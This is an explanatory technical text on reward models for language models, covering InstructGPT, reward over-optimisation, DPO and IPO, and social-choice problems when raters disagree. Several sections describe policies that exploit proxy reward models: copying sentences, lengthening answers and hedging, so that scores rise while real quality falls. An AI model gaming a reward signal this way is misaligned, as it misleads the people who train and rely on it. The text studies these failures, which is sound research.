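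Robotics researchers still use the method, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls the 2017 reward network the standard design. But people now supply fewer of the judgments. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) describes a shift to simulated raters and learned models. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) generates comparisons automatically from more than a million recordings, for example by treating a partly rewound video of a successful attempt as worse than the original.

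## Reward models for language models

The 2017 method also suited language models, because a good summary, like a backflip, is hard to define with a formula. A language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and drawing one. It is therefore already a policy, with tokens as its actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Three of the six researchers behind the 2017 paper took part.

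### From story endings to instructions

In the first task, the language model continued passages from novels in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters saw four continuations and picked the best. The reward model r scored each continuation, and the researchers trained it with the softmax loss over the four scores.

About 5,000 choices were enough for this task. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one.

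Summaries went less well. Once the model had been trained on 60,000 human choices, raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and raters slightly preferred a summary that just repeated the post's first three sentences. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers and the raters also had different ideas of a good summary. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

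In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summaries of Reddit posts, using larger models and supervising the raters much more closely. Raters now compared two summaries at a time. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On one set of pairs, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

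The resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries beat them in 43%. Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the success rate by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for a larger version of the trained model with 6.7 billion parameters.

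Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward model to learning to rank and cite Joachims's work on clicks. They don't cite Bradley and Terry or Luce, whom Christiano and colleagues had credited for the same loss in 2017.

The third project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), covered many kinds of instructions, from brainstorming to translation. About 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. The trained models were called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the InstructGPT model was as large as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time.

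| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Style, summaries | Summaries | Instructions |
| Judgment | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Data | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for 33,207 prompts |
| Parameters in the reward model | 774 million | 1.3 or 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
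| Agreement | 38% to 46%, researchers with raters (chance: 25%) | 72%, between raters (chance: 50%) | 72.6%, between raters (chance: 50%) |

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. If every pair were equally hard, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each rater sides with the majority 84% of the time, which is also how often a perfect model would predict a rater's answer. If some pairs were obvious and raters chose at random on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. Depending on how difficulty varied between pairs, these models may have been close to the limit or more than 10 points below it.

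### Why the pairs from one ranking stay together

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. Ranking saves the contractors time because they read the prompt and each answer only once. Ouyang and colleagues dropped pairs that a contractor had marked as ties.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain less information than 36 separate comparisons. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. The pairs also come from the same nine texts and usually reflect one contractor's opinion.

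At first, the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one data set. The reward model then overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs but getting worse at predicting new ones. An answer from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so in shuffled data it would be used for eight separate updates of the network. This has much the same effect as making several passes through the data, which also caused overfitting.

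The remedy was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. The program scores each answer once, adds up the pushes from every pair and then adjusts the network. For one prompt, the loss is

loss = −[2/(K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the better answer in a pair and y_l the worse one. The factor in front turns the sum into an average, so a ranking of nine doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

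Suppose four answers start with equal scores. Each of the six pairs then gives a push of 0.5, upward for the winner and downward for the loser. The best answer wins all three of its pairs, for a total push of +1.5. The second wins two and loses one, for +0.5. The third and fourth get −0.5 and −1.5. Dividing these totals by six, the number of pairs, gives +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25.

Keeping the pairs together also saves computation. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and scoring each pair separately would take 72 runs of the network instead of nine. Burges and colleagues had sped up RankNet in the same way.

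### One number in place of the next token

The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, researchers replace this layer with one that computes a single weighted sum, so the network takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs one number. This final step is the same as in the linear version of RankNet, except that the features come from the language model instead of being designed by engineers.

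This design is still standard, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters and notes that larger reward models generally do better on new data. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the network raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. But Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters was unstable, so they used one with 6 billion to train policies of every size, including 175 billion.

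A reward model built from a language model starts with a grasp of meaning that it could hardly learn from a few thousand comparisons. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of the two reward models in the summary project scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was also clearly biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

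Instructions to raters can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward modesty about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly.

### Scores for different prompts are not comparable

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score:

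r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The term c(x) cancels when we subtract the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that r and r′ therefore give exactly the same preference probabilities. A reward model has an arbitrary constant for every prompt, as a search engine's scores do for every query, whereas Thurstone's scale had only one.

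If the answers to one prompt score 2 and 1, and the answers to another score −4 and −5, the model predicts the same 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer in both cases. The comparisons don't imply that the answer scoring 1 is better than the one scoring −4. The constant added to each prompt's scores is not random, because all prompts share one network, but no comparison corrects it if it is misleading.

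Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by the same amount so that the example answers written by contractors averaged 0. This left the differences between prompts unchanged. The average scores of two policies are still comparable if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant appears in both averages. But a rule such as "discard every answer below 0" may reject good answers to one prompt and accept bad answers to another.

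Ziegler and colleagues relied on an absolute score in this way. They scaled the scores to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. This was a penalty on a typical passage, but it would have been a bonus on one where the scores happened to centre on −2.

### Training with a penalty for drift

A policy that only maximises the reward model's score can end up writing text unlike anything the raters saw. All three projects therefore subtracted a penalty:

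R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty for that answer is 0.69β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

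In the style task, the penalty for moving away from the starting model helped define the goal. Raters judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep passages coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this reward has a simple form. For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

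r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

With this expression in place of r, the average of R becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Adding the arbitrary constant c(x) to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every e^(r/β) and Z by the same number, so the optimum does not change.

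For two answers, the training multiplies the odds of the better one by e^(gap/β).

| Gap between the scores | Raters expected to prefer the better answer | Odds multiplied by, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 403 | 10 trillion |

With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. A search engine would treat the two gaps identically because both put the answers in the same order. But a policy that started out equally likely to write either answer would write the higher-scoring one 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% of the time with a gap of 3. The same shares of raters are expected to prefer that answer, because the optimal policy follows Luce's choice rule when β = 1 and the starting probabilities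 are equal. With a smaller β, the policy would favor the higher-scoring answer more strongly than the raters do.

Because the reward gap between two answers reflects how reliably raters tell them apart, training can reward a trivial difference more than an important one. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one, while 75% prefer an answer without a subtle factual error. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds against the spelling mistake by 99 and the odds against the factual error by 3.

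Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. With that value, even a reward gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 150 at the optimum. In practice, training stops well before the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward possible at each distance from the starting model, and their policies still earned clearly less than this after 2 million practice texts. When β is small, the result therefore depends on the length of training as well as the penalty.

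### When a higher score means a worse answer

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked raters to judge the summaries. At first the summaries improved as the penalty weakened, but then they got worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

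This is over-optimisation, and measuring it with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs many fresh judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the answers with the gold model.

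They optimised with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but the distribution of the answers it selects differs from the starting model's by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

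Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1.00 at d = 2, and returns to zero at d = 4, while the proxy's score rises throughout.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. They acknowledge that their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope would be infinite.

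Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimisation.

The penalty for drift did not prevent over-optimisation in these experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

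They give two main reasons why an answer with a higher proxy score may not be better. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, selecting for high proxy scores also favors answers whose errors happen to be positive. When the true score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has a true score only 1 point above average, on average. This kind of noise slows improvement but can't make the true score fall.

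The second reason can explain the fall. Longer answers may always have been better in the raters' comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length is useless or harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to errors like this outside the range of the training data.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should reduce such errors. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance and the constants stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of bd log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. Earlier experiments by Ziegler and colleagues support it, since about two thirds of the time raters preferred summaries from a policy trained with continuing feedback to summaries from one trained on comparisons collected in advance. But continuing feedback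 was hard to run because careless raters could influence the training before anyone noticed, so the next project collected comparisons in large batches.

These experiments measure how well a proxy imitates another reward model. They leave out the difference between what raters choose and what people want, such as the preference for copied summaries in 2019. The labels were also unusually clean, because they always favoured the answer that the gold model scored higher. The curves for human raters could have different constants or a different shape, but Stiennon and colleagues also found a fall in quality with real raters, so the problem isn't an artefact of the design. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Such a law would help anyone deciding how many comparisons to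 pay for.

### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the best policy can also be used in reverse. If a policy is the optimum for some reward, then its probabilities reveal that reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. One puts the expression for r into the pairwise logistic loss. Z(x) would be impossible to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers and cancels like any other constant that depends only on the prompt. What remains is

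loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

This method, known as DPO, still uses the Bradley–Terry model, with β log(π/π₀) as the latent score. It depends on the fact that only score differences within a prompt affect the model's probabilities, which is also why scores for different prompts can't be compared.

Suppose the starting model writes answer A with probability 0.02 and answer B with probability 0.04, and raters prefer A. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.693, as it is for every pair. If training changes both probabilities to 0.03, A's probability is 1.5 times its starting value and B's is 0.75 times its starting value. With β = 1, the gap between the scores is log(1.5/0.75) = 0.69, the predicted preference for A is 67%, and the loss is 0.405.

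In this example, the policy still generates B as often as A. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed, so a policy can give the better answer a higher score and still be more likely to generate the worse one. If the probabilities were 0.025 for A and 0.035 for B, the predicted preference for A would be 59%, but the policy would generate B more often.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of reinforcement learning, with almost no tuning. It leaves open whether over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that it does. As the policies moved away from the starting model, their success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. A quadratic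 in d fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

### Unanimous raters

In 2023, Azar and colleagues objected to what the Bradley–Terry model does when raters agree completely. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the fitted gap is log[p/(1 − p)], and the best policy multiplies A's odds by

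[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

As p approaches 1, the gap grows without bound. In the limit, the best policy never writes B, however strong the penalty for drift, because infinity raised to any positive power is still infinite. An unbeaten player in Zermelo's model also gets an infinite score, but here the score determines what a language model writes.

Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so most of their recorded preferences were unanimous. A separate reward model reduces the problem this causes, because one network has to fit all the pairs and training usually stops after one pass through the data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the concern of Azar and colleagues that DPO loses this protection and can push the policy towards always giving a single answer.

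Their remedy is to reward the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reward of an answer as the probability that raters prefer it to a random answer from the starting model. This lies between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. The method is called identity preference optimisation, or IPO. Its loss for a pair is

(log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

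where τ replaces β as the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the better answer by exactly e^(1/(2τ)), and any larger change increases it. Joachims's ranking method also set a target for the gap, but it had no objection to exceeding the target.

The number 1/(2τ) follows from the reward. Suppose A and B are the only answers, the starting model writes them equally often, and everyone prefers A. A random answer from that model is A half the time and B half the time. A has an even chance against itself and always beats B, so it wins with probability 0.75 overall, while B wins with probability 0.25. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by τ gives 1/(2τ). If only a share p prefers A, the gap is p − 0.5, and the opposing labels in the data lower the fitted value to (p − 0.5)/τ.

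| Raters who prefer A | A's odds multiplied by, DPO with β = 1 | IPO with τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 7.1 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 7.4 |
| 100% | infinite | 7.4 |

With these settings, the two methods give nearly the same results when raters are divided and diverge as raters approach unanimity. IPO treats 99% and 99.9% agreement almost the same. This keeps a few unanimous labels from having too much influence, but it also obscures a real difference if thousands of raters have established it.

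According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues supported their argument with an artificial problem in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. The example shows that this overfitting can happen, but not how often it harms real language models. IPO's fixed target also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the starting model favours the worse answer strongly enough, a policy can reach zero loss under IPO and still be more likely to write that answer. With τ = 0.25, this happens whenever the worse answer starts out more than 7.4 times as likely as the better one.

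### Reward models beside checkers and written judgments

For some tasks, a program can check an answer directly, for instance by comparing a number with the solution or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, recommends such verifiable rewards wherever the task allows them. The program always gives the same answer the same score and needs very little computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. The guide reserves learned reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as general helpfulness. This advice doesn't show how much companies rely on each kind of reward in training.

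Generative reward models are an alternative to reward models with a single output, even for open-ended answers. They are language models that write out a judgment before they give a score or name a winner. *E-GenRM* (2026) applies them to shopping assistants. It cites RM-R1, whose title describes reward modelling as a form of reasoning, as related work. A generative reward model can work through an answer step by step in its written judgment, and people can read the judgment to see what the score was based on.

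A judge that writes about each answer also takes more computing than a Bradley–Terry reward model, which, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* emphasises, needs only one run of the network per answer. Ouyang and colleagues scored 256,000 answers in each training run. A judge that wrote 300 tokens about each one would have to produce about 77 million tokens, generating those within each judgment one at a time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore remains attractive when training needs many scores quickly.

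Comparisons can also add to a verifiable reward. A test suite for computer code gives every program that passes the same reward, even if one is clear and another barely works. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) groups a coding system's attempts at a task by outcome, compares attempts within each group in pairs, and fits a Bradley–Terry score to every attempt. Each score is a free parameter, as in Zermelo's tournaments, rather than a network's prediction. For groups of five or more, the method makes comparisons in a limited number of rounds modelled on Swiss chess tournaments, so eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of 28. A penalty on large scores keeps the score of an unbeaten attempt finite.

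## One reward score for raters who disagree

The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT often disagreed with one another. The reward model takes no account of who made each comparison, so fitting it treats all the comparisons as if one slightly unreliable judge had made them. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the task as finding a reward that explains the preferences of "an agent". Thurstone had pooled his students' answers in the same way, but only to measure opinion. Developers train language models on the pooled score, so it affects what the models write.

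### A split vote and a cycle

Suppose 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, 49% prefer B, and each rater always makes the same choice. The fitted gap is log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 in favour of A. A single judge who found the answers almost equally good would produce the same gap but would hardly care which one the model gave, whereas either answer would disappoint about half of the divided group.

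Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer an answer. If A's supporters think it 1 point better than B, and B's supporters think B 10 points better than A, then B is 4.4 points better on average. The fitted gap is still 0.04 in favour of A, and training can widen this lead. With a β of 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the optimal policy multiplies A's odds against B by e^(0.04/0.02), or 7.4. A policy that initially wrote the two answers equally often would then write A 88% of the time.

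*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on users' comparisons learns to leave the grant out, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives the others of information they badly need.

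Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably tell from comparisons alone which option has the higher average value. If half the raters think B is 3 points better than A and the other half think it is 1 point worse, B is better by 1 point on average. If the first half instead think B is 1 point better and the other half think it is 3 points worse, B is worse by 1 point on average. The comparisons look the same in both cases, because half the raters choose B and half choose A.

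Disagreement can also produce a cycle, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 1780s.

Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, as it would for one person with no preferences, although the three raters have firm opinions and actually split two to one. No other scores would fit better, because the score differences around any loop must add up to zero, while here each step around the loop has log-odds of log 2.

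### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They show that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower, so with three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. For pairwise data, an option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

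The proof is close to Zermelo's result that a round robin ranks players by their wins. Let p(a, c) be the share of raters who prefer a to c. At the minimum of the loss, the score of every option a satisfies

λs_a + Σ_c σ(s_a − s_c) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where the sums run over all the other options and λ is the strength of an optional penalty on large scores. The right side is a's Borda count, apart from a constant factor. Without the penalty, this is Zermelo's equation with shares of raters in place of wins. As in his result, an option with a higher score has a larger left side, and the penalty term only adds to the difference. The scores and the Borda counts must therefore put the options in the same order.

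The theorem determines only the order of the scores. It assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that each option's score can be set independently of the others. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, since one network computes all the scores from limited data.

An option can lose under Borda count even if a majority prefers it to every other option. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C last, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A.

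| Option | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average share | Fitted score | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.03 | 6.0 |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 1.17 | 2.8 |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 0 | 2.0 |

A beats both rivals by majority vote and has by far the highest average value, but B gets the highest score because it beats C by such a wide margin. Without C, the fitted gap would be 0.41 in favour of A. The collective order of A and B therefore depends on whether raters also judged C. This differs from the problem with Luce's axiom, because C affects the fitted scores, but once those are fixed, the model's odds for A against B don't depend on C.

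*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out that Borda-like training can fail to give the highest score to an option that beats every other head to head. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. If the aim is to avoid answers that many people dislike, B is a reasonable compromise, because no rater puts it last, whereas 40% put A last.

Raters can also influence a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a third of the people who like A best falsely choose C over B. The share choosing B over C then falls from 90% to 70%, B's average falls to 55%, and A comes first with 60%.

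In a test with artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while those above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so each option's average value equaled its number. Across all raters, an option at 0.79 beat an average of 89% of the others, but one at 0.9 beat only 50%. The fitted scores closely followed these shares rather than the average values.

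Hidden context does less harm when it acts like ordinary noise. If raters' deviations from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the fitted scores rank the options by average value, under mild conditions on the noise. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

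### Near-copies among the answers

Language models often produce several nearly identical answers to a prompt, which can distort the scores. The effect is clearest when raters pick the best of four answers, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues. Suppose three of the answers are nearly identical and formal, and the fourth is casual. If 60% of raters prefer formal answers and 40% prefer casual ones, the formal answers split their 60% and get 20% each, while the casual answer gets 40%. Training with the softmax loss then scores the casual answer log 2, or 0.69, above each formal one, although most raters prefer formal answers. This happens because Luce's choice rule treats the three copies as separate options, as it did with the buses.

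Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, since 60% of raters choose the formal answer whichever copy they see. But adding a slightly worse copy of an answer can still change the order. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and B′ is a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Then 60% rank the answers A, B, B′ and 40% rank them B, B′, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, while B gets 40% against A and 100% against B′, an average of 70%. With free scores, adding B′ changes the fitted gap from 0.41 in favour of A to 0.31 in favour of B.

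*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Procaccia and others that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss makes it robust to copies.

A network whose features barely distinguish B from B′ also offers some protection, because it has to give the two answers nearly the same score, which keeps A about 0.4 ahead. However, such a network may fail to learn that B is better than B′, even though every rater agrees that it is.

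### Tests from voting theory

Researchers in social choice, the study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions a good rule should always meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the rewards produce it.

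When each answer has its own free score and every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. The model fails pairwise majority consistency. In the table above, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the fitted scores put B first.

Ge and colleagues studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. A reward model has this form if only its last layer is trainable. They proved that fitting linear rewards can violate both axioms with the logistic loss and a wide class of other convex losses, including the one in Joachims's ranking method. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that the proof works once the value is corrected.

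A small example, loosely modeled on that proof, shows how a single reward score can fail to reflect a preference that all raters share. Suppose answers have two features, length and accuracy, both measured relative to answer C. Two thirds of the raters value length plus three times accuracy, and the other third prefer shorter answers regardless of accuracy. All six pairs appear equally often, and raters always pick the answer they value more.

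| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but C gets the higher reward. The best fit gives length a weight of 0.34 and accuracy a weight of 0.19. D would get the higher reward only if accuracy had more than twice the weight of length. The groups disagree about every other pair, and those pairs largely determine the weights because their features differ by about 1 or 2. The features of C and D differ by at most 0.01, so this pair has almost no effect on the weights, even though all the raters agree on it.

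More flexible rewards don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their examples become more elaborate as the reward becomes more flexible, from 8 answers for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These theorems show that violations are possible, but give little indication of how often a large network trained on real comparisons would overrule a unanimous preference.

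Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the right data can restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow in feature space from one answer to the other. Under some further assumptions, if the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, no kind of difference dominates the fit, and the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons aren't spread this evenly, so the researchers propose studying whether developers could get closer to an even spread by selecting or reweighting comparisons.

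They apply the axiom mainly to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which they treat as the voters. Unanimity is more relevant there because three principles will often agree on a pair of answers, while hundreds of people rarely will.

Another approach is to change the voting rule. Ge and colleagues show that counting only which answer the majority prefers, not the size of the majority, restores pairwise majority consistency. But with linear rewards, no rule that uses only this information can guarantee Pareto optimality. They therefore designed a rule based on the Copeland score, which is the number of rivals that an answer beats by majority vote. The rule fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some linear reward could put there without violating a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms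 if a linear reward can describe each rater's own ranking. However, it requires the majority's choice for each pair, and most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one contractor.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about raters. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and find the smallest total correction that makes a linear reward satisfy the axioms. Because these corrections can't help with new answers, they also developed a version that penalises mistakes in the linear part. On a data set with labels from individual raters, this version's linear reward violated the axioms 16% less often than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss.

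### When a richer representation exposes disagreement

Before a reward model computes a score, it turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* whether a more detailed embedding always helps when raters disagree. They call preferences rationalisable if some set of scores can reproduce them.

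A reward model's excess loss, which is its loss above the lowest that any predictor could achieve, can be split into two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers that raters distinguish but the embedding does not. The agreement cost comes from preferences that could be predicted from the embedding but that no set of scores can reproduce.

The cycle described earlier illustrates both. If the embedding gives A and C the same numbers, they must receive the same score, and the preferences between them and the third answer average out to an even split. The excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is then all embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three answers, the cycle becomes visible, but the best scores are still equal, and the same 0.057 is agreement cost.

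Dong and colleagues report experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, in which larger embeddings lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The rise beyond that size probably reflects limited data or imperfect fitting. Disagreement alone can't explain it, because a larger embedding that contains a smaller one can reproduce all its scores by ignoring the extra numbers, so the lowest achievable loss never increases. The split is still useful because it shows that a larger network can't remove the part of the error that comes from cycles.

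### Scores that include the disagreement

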